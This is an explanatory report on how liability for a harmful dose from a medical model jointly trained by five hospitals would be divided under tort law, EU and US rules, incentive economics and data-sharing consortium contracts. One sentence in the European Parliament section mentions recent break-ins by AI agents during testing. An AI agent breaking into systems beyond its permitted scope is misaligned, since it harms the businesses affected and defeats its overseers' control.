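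B's patient can identify and sue everyone who trained the model, so the number of suspects is not an obstacle. But both hunters in *Summers* had been careless, so the doctrine does not shift the burden of proof to all five institutions if A to D kept good records and only E did not. It would fit better if A and E had both skipped the agreed dosing checks and either one's records alone could have produced the error. If the error arose only from the two sets of records in combination, both were causes and the patient would not need *Summers*.

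In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court heard the case of a woman who developed a tumour after her mother took a drug during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. She could not find out which of about 200 companies had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made those pills.

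The hospitals' shares of the records are a weaker basis for dividing damages than market share was in *Sindell*. The companies in that case made the drug to the same formula, so a company with a tenth of the market had probably caused about a tenth of the injuries. The hospitals' records are not interchangeable, and E's could have caused nearly all the wrong doses or none, whatever its share. Dividing the €1 million by share of records would also make A pay €400,000, B €300,000, C €150,000, D €100,000 and E €50,000, even if some of them had done nothing wrong.

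Under the doctrine of concerted action, people who commit a wrong together are each liable for it. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two drivers were racing on a public road in Delaware when one of them hit another car. The court upheld the liability of both, including the driver who had not hit it. The hospitals also acted together, but training a medical model is lawful, whereas racing on a public road was itself careless. The doctrine would fit if the hospitals had agreed to skip the test on kidney patients to meet a deadline, knowing that this was dangerous.

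Joint enterprise goes further, because each member is liable for the others' negligence. Many courts require an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest and an equal right of control. The Texas Supreme Court applied this test in *St. Joseph Hospital v. Wolff* (2002), about a trainee surgeon whom a Houston hospital had sent to work in Austin. The hospital ran the training programme with a local foundation, but the court rejected the claim of joint enterprise because it found no shared financial interest of the required kind.

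That ruling would help the five hospitals. They have an agreement and a common purpose, but they do not share profits, and the coordinator decides on the release. A consortium that sold licences, divided the income and gave each hospital an equal vote would be much closer to a joint enterprise. Hospital D might then have to pay for harm caused by hospital E's negligence, even if D had been careful.

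### Newer US law on AI modifiers

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. The law does not automatically make those who modify an AI liable, and E could still argue that its update had no effect on the dose.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, along with a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case did not establish that a model supplier is liable, but B's patient could cite the ruling to support a claim against one.

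Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, deployers who substantially modify an AI system would be liable as developers. Hospital C could fall under such a rule because it retuned the model, much as it could under the European directive. California is also testing how far a developer's duties extend before release. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

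### Dividing the €1 million

Suppose a court finds three parties at fault. The coordinator released the program without testing it on kidney patients, A failed to run a test it had promised, and E skipped the agreed check of its dosing records. The court sets their shares at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. B and its clinician did nothing wrong. The coordinator is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. A pays €300,000 and E pays €200,000, and the patient does not receive the coordinator's €500,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the whole €1 million from either A or E, and whichever pays can then seek contribution from the other. The patient is fully compensated, and A and E have to settle how to divide the coordinator's share.

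If each can recover only the other's original share, the split depends heavily on whom the patient chooses to claim from. If A pays first, it recovers €200,000 from E and bears €800,000. If E pays first, it recovers €300,000 from A and bears €700,000, although its fault was smaller. Many legal systems avoid this by dividing the insolvent party's share among the others. Under the German Civil Code, for example, the remaining debtors have to cover the shortfall. Dividing the missing €500,000 in the ratio 30 to 20 adds €300,000 to A's share and €200,000 to E's.

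Some US states combine the two rules. Since 1986, negligent parties in California have generally been jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical costs, but only severally liable for losses such as pain. If the €1 million consists of €700,000 in economic losses and €300,000 for pain, the patient loses only €150,000, the coordinator's half of the amount for pain.

| Rule | Patient receives | A bears | E bears |
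|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €500,000 | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| Joint and several; A pays first and the shortfall stays with it | €1,000,000 | €800,000 | €200,000 |
| Joint and several; E pays first and the shortfall stays with it | €1,000,000 | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| Joint and several; A and E divide the shortfall | €1,000,000 | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| California's combination; A and E divide the economic shortfall | €850,000 | €510,000 | €340,000 |

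The Product Liability Directive provides for joint and several liability, and a contract cannot limit what the patient may claim. Both rules cover only parties that are liable under the directive. If E's update is not a component, the patient has to sue E for negligence, and national law determines whether E owes the full amount. If every liable party is insolvent, the directive allows states to pay victims from a compensation fund but does not require them to set one up.

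The argument for several liability is that nobody should pay for another's fault. E was responsible for a fifth of the harm, and the coordinator's insolvency did not increase E's fault. Joint and several liability also encourages patients to sue whoever has the most money, so a large hospital with a small share of the blame could have to pay all the damages.

On the other hand, somebody has to bear the missing €500,000, and the patient is the only one of the three who did nothing wrong. A and E chose to work with the coordinator and could have asked whether it had money or insurance, while the patient probably didn't know it existed. In *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (Comité de Bioética, 2026), the national ethics committees of Portugal, Spain and Italy describe liability as a safeguard for the people involved, especially the most vulnerable, which fits this view.

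The case for joint and several liability is stronger because a model's behaviour is hard to trace. A court might have little evidence for the shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Under several liability, any mistake about an insolvent party's share changes what the patient receives. If the coordinator's true share was 30 per cent rather than 50, the patient has lost €200,000 too much. Under joint and several liability, the parties that hold the evidence bear the cost of such mistakes.

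E can still reasonably complain if it was a small hospital with no say in choosing the coordinator. Dividing the shortfall in proportion to fault partly answers this complaint, because E then bears €400,000 instead of €700,000. How these rules affect each hospital's willingness to take care, or to join, is a separate question from fairness.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

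The withdrawal probably matters less to B's patient than one might expect. According to one of its recitals, the proposal did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only gives advice and a person then decides what to do. B's clinician approved the draft, so the proposed presumption might not have applied. The presumption would have been more useful if the program had sent instructions straight to patients.

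The European Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new law that also covers testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

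Kokalari's reply does not deal with compensation. The AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not give an injured patient a claim for damages. The Product Liability Directive answers van Sparrentak's comparison better, because from 9 December it treats the maker of an AI system much like the maker of a charger. However, it leaves out harm to businesses and many harms without physical or psychological injury. Recent break-ins by AI agents during testing have drawn attention to the lack of cover for businesses. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when companies' experiments cause harm.

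The larger gap for patients arises when a hospital uses AI it didn't make. If the coordinator's open program falls outside the directive and B was not negligent, the patient may receive nothing. Making deployers liable without fault would close this gap. Blycha and colleagues, who write mainly about AI agents, call this an open legal question and warn that such liability could discourage organisations from using AI if they cannot manage or insure the risk. B could at least decide whether to use the program and how to check its drafts, but liability without fault would also make it pay for errors in records it was never allowed to see.

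## How sharing the loss affects each institution's care

A rule that compensates hospital B's patient in full can still give the five hospitals too little reason to prevent the next overdose. A hospital that checks its dosing records pays the full cost of the checks, but if the hospitals split any loss, most of the benefit of avoiding one goes to the other four.

Suppose the joint model could cause a single €1 million loss in any year. Each hospital that skips the checks raises the chance of that loss by 10 percentage points, which adds €100,000 to the group's expected annual loss. The checks cost each hospital €30,000 a year. All five hospitals should run them, since the group would spend €150,000 to avoid an expected loss of €500,000.

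Under equal sharing, however, each hospital pays €200,000 when the loss occurs. A hospital that makes the checks lowers the chance of that payment by 10 percentage points, which saves it €20,000 on average, but the checks cost €30,000. This is true whatever the others do, so no hospital makes the checks. Each then faces an expected payment of €100,000, more than three times the cost of the checks.

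Sharing the loss by number of records changes the result only for the largest hospitals. A would pay 40 per cent of any loss, so the checks would save it €40,000 and be worth making. B would break even. E, whose records are under suspicion, would save only €5,000 and so have the least reason to check them.

No other way of dividing the €1 million loss would make the checks worth €30,000 to all five hospitals. They are worth that much to a hospital only if its share of the loss is at least €300,000, and five such shares would total €1.5 million.

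### Holmström's theorem

The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups whose members produce something together and share the proceeds. "Moral hazard" is the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the cost. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes that fills in gaps in the proof, sets out the assumptions:

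- The team has at least two members, and each chooses how much effort to make.
- More effort by anyone raises the team's output x, though each further unit of effort adds no more than the one before.
- Members care only about their pay and the cost of their own effort.
- Everyone can observe the output, but not who made how much effort, so pay can depend only on x.
- The members share out exactly what they produce. If sᵢ(x) is the pay of member i, then Σᵢ sᵢ(x) = x for every x.

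Let a\* be the efforts that give the team the largest total gain after costs, with everyone making some effort. The theorem is that no such sharing rule makes a\* an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own effort alone.

At a\*, the last unit of each member's effort costs as much as it adds to the output. Under a smooth sharing rule, a member will therefore make that effort only if their own pay rises by a full euro for every extra euro of output. The members can't all receive that, because they have to share each extra euro among themselves.

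Border points out that this argument does not cover rules with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. In the full proof, one member slacks off slightly and output falls by a small amount ε. To deter this, the rule has to cut that member's pay by about ε, and since nobody knows who slacked off, it has to cut everyone's pay by that much. In a team of five, the cuts total about 5ε but the team has lost only ε, so the rule cannot share out exactly what remains.

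The same reasoning applies to losses. Each hospital either makes the checks or doesn't, which is a simpler choice than the one in the theorem, so equal sharing would work if the checks cost less than €20,000. Where hospitals can vary their care gradually, the group does best if each hospital keeps spending on care until another euro would save the group only one euro. A hospital that receives a fifth of the saving stops well before that point.

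The theorem assumes that no one can tell who was careless. If an investigator could show that E's records alone had caused the loss, E could have to pay for all of it, and the checks would then save E the full €100,000. So methods of tracing a harmful behaviour could help prevent harm as well as settle who pays for it.

### Four remedies and what they cost

The hospitals could also agree on a set of checks that an auditor can verify, and make only those that skipped the checks pay for a loss. If E alone skipped them, it would save €30,000 but owe the whole €1 million if a loss occurred, which gives it an expected bill of €100,000. If all five skipped them, each would again have an expected bill of €100,000, which it could avoid entirely by spending €30,000 on the checks. All five would therefore make the checks.

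Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, reach a similar result for two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. ("Tortfeasor" is the legal term for a wrongdoer.) If the law requires the level of care that is best for society and both firms can pay, joint and several liability for negligence leads both to meet the standard. Several liability may not, because if only one firm is careless, it pays only a share of the loss based on how much it dumped, and nobody pays the rest.

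Strict liability applies even to careful firms, and under either rule it gives firms too little reason to take care. Kornhauser and Revesz assume that each additional tonne of waste does more damage than the last. For example, suppose the damage in thousands of euros is the square of the total number of tonnes dumped. If two firms dump 3 tonnes each, the damage is €36,000 and each owes €18,000. If one of them dumps a fourth tonne, the damage rises by €13,000 to €49,000, but that firm's share, now four sevenths, rises by only €10,000 to €28,000. The other firm pays the remaining €3,000 for waste it did not dump.

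A standard takes work, because somebody has to write it and check that the hospitals meet it. It also covers only the dangers its writers thought of. A list of checks for wrong doses would not have revealed that hospital C's records lacked reminders.

Courts can also misjudge whether a hospital met the standard. For fields such as medical malpractice, where courts make errors and wrongdoers may be insolvent, *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2014) favours making a careless party pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In the earlier retraining example, errors appeared in 40 of the 50 models that used E's records and 5 of the 50 that did not, so roughly 35 of every 40 errors in models that used the records would be due to them. If E had been careless, it would pay 87.5 per cent of the loss, or €875,000.

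Another remedy is to charge the hospitals more than the loss. Border shows that many rules produce the best efforts if the team is allowed to discard some of its money. One such rule pays each member a fixed amount if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise. The five hospitals could each agree to pay €350,000 whenever the €1 million loss occurs. The checks would then save each hospital €35,000, which is enough to justify doing them.

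This penalty needs no evidence of who was careless, but it is harsh. A hospital that made every check would still pay €350,000 for another hospital's mistake, and might prefer not to join. After the patient received the €1 million, the five would also have €750,000 left over and a strong incentive to refund it to themselves. If they expected this refund from the start, the penalty would not change their behaviour.

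Someone outside the group therefore has to take the surplus. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) calls this outsider a "budget-breaker" and gives the example of a venture capitalist who funds a team of inventors. For the hospitals, it could be an insurer that compensates the patient, collects €350,000 from each hospital and keeps the difference. If a loss occurred in 2 per cent of years despite the checks, the insurer would gain an average of €15,000 a year and could cut each hospital's premium by €3,000 in return.

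However, an insurer that gains €750,000 from an accident has little reason to warn anyone of a danger. The coordinator would be a worse choice for this role, because it also decides whether to release the model. The coordinator could instead bear the whole loss in exchange for a fixed fee from each hospital. It would then have a strong reason to test the joint model on kidney patients, but the hospitals would save no money by checking their records.

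The hospitals could instead monitor each other. According to *Bengt Holmstrom and the black box of the firm*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist to monitor people who work in teams. Holmström replied that outside shareholders can solve the free-riding problem even if they monitor nobody. In joint training, monitoring is difficult because the hospitals aren't allowed to see each other's records, and because the monitors can free-ride too. Suppose an audit of E costs €25,000 and prevents an expected loss of €100,000. Under equal sharing, a hospital that pays for the audit alone saves €20,000, which is less than the audit costs. If all five split the cost, each pays €5,000 to save €20,000.

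An agreed standard, with audits that all five hospitals pay for, looks like the best of these remedies because it requires evidence only of what a hospital did, not of how its records affected the model.

### When one of them cannot pay

Liability gives a party with no assets little reason to be careful, since it has nothing to pay damages with. Kornhauser and Revesz show that this can also make the other parties less careful, which they call a "domino" effect.

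Suppose the coordinator has no money and releases the program without testing it. Patients lose €1 million if hospital E checks its records and €1.2 million if it doesn't. E and the coordinator are strictly liable in equal shares. The table shows how much E would save by checking its records.

| E's assets | Cost of the checks | Saving under joint and several liability | Saving under several liability |
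|---|---|---|---|
| €700,000 | €50,000 | Nothing | €100,000 |
| €5 million | €150,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 |

If E has €700,000, joint and several liability bankrupts it whether it owes €1 million or €1.2 million, so it skips the checks. Under several liability it owes €500,000 or €600,000, which it can pay, so it has a reason to make the checks. If E has €5 million, it makes the more expensive checks only under joint and several liability, because it bears the whole extra loss only under that rule.

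Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better at preventing harm. Joint and several liability is still better for the patient, but a consortium that relies on it should find out whether every member could pay a large claim. Liability insurance would help if the premium depends on whether the hospital makes the checks. Otherwise the insurer bears the loss, and the hospital again has little to gain from being careful.

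### The Shapley value

Some harms are hard to divide even with perfect evidence. Under a "but for" test, a party causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without that party's conduct. In the earlier case of two updates that were harmless separately, hospitals C and D each caused the whole €1 million loss under this test, so the amounts attributed to them add up to €2 million.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the loss so that the shares add up to the total. One imagines the parties joining one at a time, records how much each adds to the loss on joining, and averages over every possible order. For party i,

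φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parties, S is any group that does not include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the loss the group would have caused alone. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

For C and D there are only two orders:

| Order | C adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|
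| C, then D | €0 | €1 million |
| D, then C | €1 million | €0 |
| Average | €500,000 | €500,000 |

The "but for" test has the opposite problem when either party's conduct would have been enough to cause the harm, because it then clears both. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss two campers who carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Each camper can say that the other's fire would have destroyed it anyway. The Shapley value again assigns each of them half the loss, because whoever comes first in the order adds all of it, and each comes first in one of the two possible orders.

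Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, apply the method to wrongdoers in general. They start from the "potential damage" of each group, which is v(S) in the formula. A judgment is acceptable if no group can object to it, which roughly means that no group pays less than the loss it would have caused alone, or more than the loss its absence would have avoided. Courts can also use a weighted version, in which the more blameworthy party pays more of the loss that the parties caused only in combination.

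Suppose E's faulty records alone would have caused a loss of €400,000, A's alone would have caused none, and together they caused €1 million. E bears the first €400,000. Splitting the remaining €600,000 equally makes E's total €700,000 and A's €300,000. If the court finds A's conduct three times as blameworthy as E's, it divides the €600,000 3 to 1, so A pays €450,000 and E pays €550,000 in total. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez show that this method corresponds to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

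To calculate the shares for all five hospitals, a court would need the loss for each of the 31 possible groups of hospitals, and for the base model alone in case it already made the error. At 50 training runs each, that would take 1,600 runs. Someone would then have to estimate how many patients each version would have harmed and how badly. If only A and E were under suspicion, it might be enough to compare four versions (with both, with only A, with only E and with neither), all of which include the other three hospitals. This would take 200 runs. The weights for blame would have to come from evidence about what each hospital did.

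Ferey and Dehez are more interested in dividing the loss fairly after the harm than in preventing it. The two aims coincide if each careless hospital adds a separate risk, because under the Shapley value it then pays for everything it added and careful hospitals pay nothing. They conflict if the harm comes only from a combination. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* gives the example of two chemicals that explode when they mix. If the two parties expect to split the damage equally, and prevention would cost either of them more than half the damage, neither may act. Charging each the full amount would give both a reason to act, but would collect twice the loss.

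### Fine-tuning games

In the examples so far, everyone decides how careful to be at the same time. In practice, a supplier or coordinator finishes its work first, and may do less if it expects a hospital to make up for it later. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it. The two agree how to split the revenue, then the generalist invests, and then the specialist decides how much to add. In one illustration, the generalist brings the model's performance to 21, the specialist raises it to 25, and the generalist takes 20 of the 25 they earn in revenue. Other specialists may free-ride by selling the model unchanged, or not use it at all.

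Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator that can set a minimum level of safety for either party. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety. If β₀ is the level after the generalist's work, β₁ the final level and δ the generalist's share of the revenue, the profits are

generalist: δβ₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

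The squared terms are the costs of making the model safer. With an equal split of the revenue, the equations give these results for minimum levels that Laufer and colleagues use as examples:

| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
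| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule on the specialist makes the model slightly less safe than no rule. Without a rule, if the generalist invested nothing in safety, the specialist would raise the final safety level to only 0.25. With the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.49 and still makes a tiny profit if it does all the safety work, so the generalist stops investing in safety.

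Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, whenever both parties receive part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires. A minimum safety level at or above the one chosen without regulation cannot backfire. When strong enough rules apply to both parties, both can earn more than they would without regulation. Each would like to promise more safety in return for the same from the other, and the rules make such promises credible. Without them, the specialist would gain by breaking its promise, because it moves last.

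Among the five hospitals, a light testing duty on hospital B alone might lead the coordinator to drop its own test on kidney patients. A serious testing duty on each institution would avoid this.

### Hospitals that do not seek profit

These models only partly fit non-profit hospitals. The fine-tuning games assume that the parties sell the model and share the revenue, but the coordinator in the invented case may be funded by grants and membership fees. A supplier that lets anyone download its model may earn nothing from the hospitals, so it would not respond to a rule that applied to the hospitals. The specialist in the games can also see how safe the model is before adding to it, while the hospitals cannot inspect each other's records.

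Holmström's theorem assumes that members care only about money and effort, but hospitals also care about patients. In the opening example, a hospital that makes the checks saves itself €20,000 and saves the other four €80,000 in total. If it valued each euro saved by the others at just over an eighth of a euro saved by itself, the checks would be worth more to it than the €30,000 they cost. Hospitals also work with each other for years, and one known for careless records might find it hard to join the next project.

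The problem is worse if a state fund or an insurer pays a hospital's claims, because the hospital may then not save even the €20,000. The department that would have to pay for the checks may also never see the saving, and it has patients of its own who need the money now. E's staff see those patients every day, but they will probably never hear about a patient harmed at hospital B through E's records.

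## What data-sharing consortia have done

Hospitals and research institutes shared patient data long before they trained models together, so they have already had to decide who is accountable when a member is careless. Most of their agreements do little to divide losses among members. The stronger deterrent is that members who break the rules can lose access to everyone else's data.

### Exchanging patient records in the United States

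A US hospital can request a new patient's records from hospitals it has never dealt with because they have all accepted the same rules. One of the oldest sets of rules, the Data Use and Reciprocal Support Agreement (DURSA), dates from 2009. It establishes trust among the members of the eHealth Exchange network, according to eHealth Exchange's *DURSA & TEFCA, Carequality Trust Agreement Highlights* (2023).

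Each member signs the DURSA and is responsible for its own acts and omissions, but not for another member's. A coordinating committee can suspend a member that poses an immediate threat. Members have to try a non-binding dispute process before they sue each other, unless they need an urgent injunction. If the five hospitals had copied these rules, hospital B could have held only E responsible for E's carelessness, and would have had to show that E was at fault.

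The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) works on a larger scale, by linking whole networks to each other. The federal office for health information technology, ONC, oversees it. Under ONC's *Common Agreement for Nationwide Health Information Interoperability Version 2.1* (2024), the contracts form a chain:

1. The Sequoia Project, a non-profit that ONC selected to run the scheme, signs the same agreement with every network.
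2. Each network signs a fixed set of terms with its participants, such as hospitals and technology companies.
3. Each participant signs those terms with anyone who connects through it, and they do the same in turn.

Nobody may change the wording of these flow-down terms, but a network can add conditions that do not conflict with them. Participants that joined before 30 June 2024 had until 27 December 2024 to accept the current terms, according to The Sequoia Project's *Summary of Required Flow-Down Provisions*.

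A network is responsible for what its participants and those further down the chain do, but not for other networks or their participants. Someone with a complaint therefore doesn't have to find out which clinic or company behind a network was at fault. A coordinator that accepted a similar rule for joint training would be responsible for hospital E's carelessness, even though it had never seen E's records.

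The agreement limits this responsibility. The responsibility is expressly not an indemnity, and a network has to compensate another only for harm caused by its own breach of the agreement. Government bodies keep their legal immunity. A network can owe Sequoia and all the other networks combined at most $2 million per incident and $5 million a year, even for negligence. If a network's breaches cost the others $3 million on each of three occasions in one year, it owes $2 million for each of the first two and $1 million for the third, so the others bear $4 million of the $9 million. The cap does not cover claims by patients, who are not parties to the agreement.

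A network also has to take reasonable steps to confirm that its participants follow the rules. If it learns of a serious breach, it sets a deadline for correcting it and can then suspend the participant or end its access. ONC's agreement gives several others the power to cut a connection:

- **Sequoia** can suspend a network after a preliminary investigation, or immediately if it finds a threat to anyone's safety or to the security of the data. It can also order a network to suspend a participant, in urgent cases within 24 hours.
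- **Another network** can stop exchanging data because of legitimate concerns about "privacy, security, accuracy, or quality". Within 30 days it must either start the formal dispute process or resume the exchange.

The words "accuracy" and "quality" matter for joint training because hospital E may have broken no privacy rule. A network that doubts another network's data does not have to wait for proof that the data harmed a patient.

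The dispute process is non-binding and cannot award damages, but a network that refuses to take part commits a serious breach. If the process fails, either side can go to court, and a network can go straight to court for an injunction against irreparable harm. ONC can make a binding decision on whether a request for records fitted its stated purpose. A suspended network can appeal to ONC. The federal rule on TEFCA in the Federal Register (2024) has separate parts on suspension, termination and the review of those decisions.

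### Epic and Health Gorilla

A lawsuit has tested how well such chains of contracts work. On 13 January 2026 Epic, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, sued the data network Health Gorilla in a federal court in California. The healthcare organisations OCHIN, Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial Health joined the suit. Health Gorilla connects other companies to TEFCA and to Carequality, a separate framework for exchanging records.

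The plaintiffs allege that several of these companies claimed to need records for treating patients but instead made money from them. Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records* puts the number of records at nearly 300,000, not counting those from organisations outside the Epic community. Hospitals generally have to answer requests made for treatment, so a company can obtain records by falsely claiming that purpose. Health Gorilla denies the allegations (MedCity News, 2026).

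On 26 February Health Gorilla announced that it had asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the suit a governance dispute that belonged in the existing contractual process, according to *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems* in Becker's Hospital Review. The newsletter Health API Guy reports that Carequality's dispute clause has an exception for injunctions, which could help the plaintiffs, but that Health Gorilla also argues the plaintiffs have no contractual rights they can enforce against it.

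That second argument points to a weakness of flow-down terms. A hospital has a contract with the network it joined through, and a company on the other side has a contract with Health Gorilla. Every contract in the chain imposes the same duties, but the hospital may be unable to enforce them against a company it has no contract with. The plaintiffs rely instead on a federal law against computer fraud and on California's business law, according to HealthLeaders.

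Epic says Health Gorilla also pleaded a "lack of actual knowledge" of any wrongdoing. HealthLeaders quotes Epic's answer that Health Gorilla had a responsibility to know why others were taking the data. Ignorance would be a poor excuse under TEFCA's Common Agreement, which makes a network responsible for its participants whether or not it knew what they were doing. But the plaintiffs are suing under statutes, which may require more than responsibility for participants to hold Health Gorilla liable.

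One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, settled in March. It admitted giving patient records to law firms and said that its predecessor had done the same since 2022. According to Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026), a judgment that both sides agreed to permanently bars GuardDog from requesting or using records through Health Gorilla's Carequality connection and orders it to delete those it already has. The contracts already allowed members to be suspended for misconduct, but someone had to notice the misconduct first.

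Someone had used the Carequality directory entry of another company, SelfRx, to take more than 100,000 records, over a third of the alleged total. SelfRx's founder stated in a sworn declaration, which Epic has published, that the company had requested the records of only 21 patients and that he did not know who took the rest. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Epic then dropped its claims against the company. This was the latest reported step in the case as of June 2026, when no ruling on Health Gorilla's request for dismissal had been reported.

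A member that acts against another member can also be sued. Particle Health, a start-up that competes with Epic in tools for health insurers, sued Epic in 2024, alleging that it used its market power to crush competition. Carequality had imposed a corrective action plan on Particle after a dispute about Particle's access to records. In September 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed five of Particle's nine claims but allowed three monopoly claims and one contract-interference claim to proceed, according to Healthcare Dive and Bloomberg Government's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025).

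An Epic spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* said the judge considered Carequality's plan "entirely reasonable". So the framework's decision fared better in court than a competitor's conduct, at least at this early stage. If hospital A competed with E for patients and wanted E out of the joint training, A would be wise to leave the decision to a neutral body.

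### Agreements for joint research

Research agreements cover partners who plan a project together, which is closer to joint training than answering requests for records is. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must normally approve research on people. The SMART IRB agreement, which more than 1,000 institutions have joined, lets one board review a study for all participating sites.

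The reviewing board can suspend its approval of the whole study or of one site. Each site remains responsible for how its own staff carry out the study, and can refuse to take part even if the board approves. The standard agreement does not require the institutions to cover each other's losses, but they can sign an indemnity addendum.

SMART IRB separates responsibility for approving a plan from responsibility for carrying it out, so a site that ignores the approved plan cannot blame the board. Under a similar arrangement, one reviewer could approve the plan for joint training while hospital E remained responsible for checking its own records. But an ethics board mainly protects the people in a study, and the patient at hospital B who was harmed by the wrong dose may never have been in the study.

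European research projects often start from a model contract called DESCA. All the partners sign it, and their assembly takes the main decisions. If a partner breaches its obligations, the coordinator gives it 30 days to fix the breach. If it doesn't, the assembly can declare it a defaulting party and end its participation. The partners can choose to settle disputes by arbitration, which is usually confidential, so outsiders rarely learn the outcome.

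Three of DESCA's standard terms would matter for the wrong dose:

- No partner guarantees that the information or materials it supplies are fit for any purpose, and whoever receives them is solely liable for how it uses them.
- Each partner is solely liable for harm to outsiders that results from carrying out its own obligations or from using the project's results.
- What a partner can owe all the others together is normally limited to its share of the project's costs, except for deliberate acts and gross negligence.

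The first term favours E, because E would not have guaranteed that its update was safe to use. The second term doesn't settle much. It seems to make B responsible for the patient's loss, because B used the project's results. But if E was obliged to check its records and did so badly, the loss also results from how E carried out its obligations. The partners would then need the same evidence about E's influence on the model as they would without the contract.

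The cap could also make E less careful. Suppose E's share of a €2 million project is €100,000. In the earlier example, the checks cost €30,000 a year and lowered the chance of a €1 million loss by 10 percentage points. If E owes at most €100,000, the checks save it only €10,000 on average. Under that cap, even a rule that made E pay for all the harm it caused would give it too little reason to check, unless a court considered skipping the checks gross negligence.

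DESCA's liability cap makes sense for ordinary research, where a small university laboratory might otherwise refuse to join. If a project produces only a paper or a prototype, its partners seldom cause each other losses much larger than the budget. A model that drafts instructions for patients can cause losses that large, and can do so after the research money has run out.

### Consortia that trained models

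Little is known about how consortia that have trained a model together divide responsibility, although they should be the closest precedents. Malpetti and colleagues found that publications on federated learning rarely discuss legal issues.

From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies in the MELLODDY project trained models to predict how candidate drugs would behave in laboratory tests. Malpetti and colleagues report an improvement of 12 per cent. The companies were competitors, so the project was designed above all to keep their data secret. They trained a shared part of the model together, using secure aggregation, and each company added a part that it trained alone and kept private.

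This design makes it easier to say who is responsible for the final model, because each company finishes its own version and is the only one to use it. If a prediction is wrong, the company can test its private part on its own data, although the fault could still lie in the shared part. A bad prediction tends to waste laboratory work before any patient takes the drug. The partners had strong reasons to settle who owned the results and who could see what, but much less reason to decide who would compensate an injured person.

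In a newer project, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other drug companies are fine-tuning OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. They are training it on their own confidential structures through a federated platform from the company Apheris. Their public announcements cover confidentiality and accuracy, but not who would bear the losses from a faulty prediction.

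The base model's licence is public, however. OpenFold3 is provided "as is" under the Apache 2.0 licence, which excludes most of its contributors' liability and makes users responsible for judging whether the software suits their purpose. Anyone who passes the software on may offer a warranty, but only on their own behalf, and must protect the original contributors against any resulting claims. If the five hospitals' base model had the same licence, a coordinator that guaranteed the joint model to the hospitals could not use the licence to recover the cost of that guarantee from the supplier.

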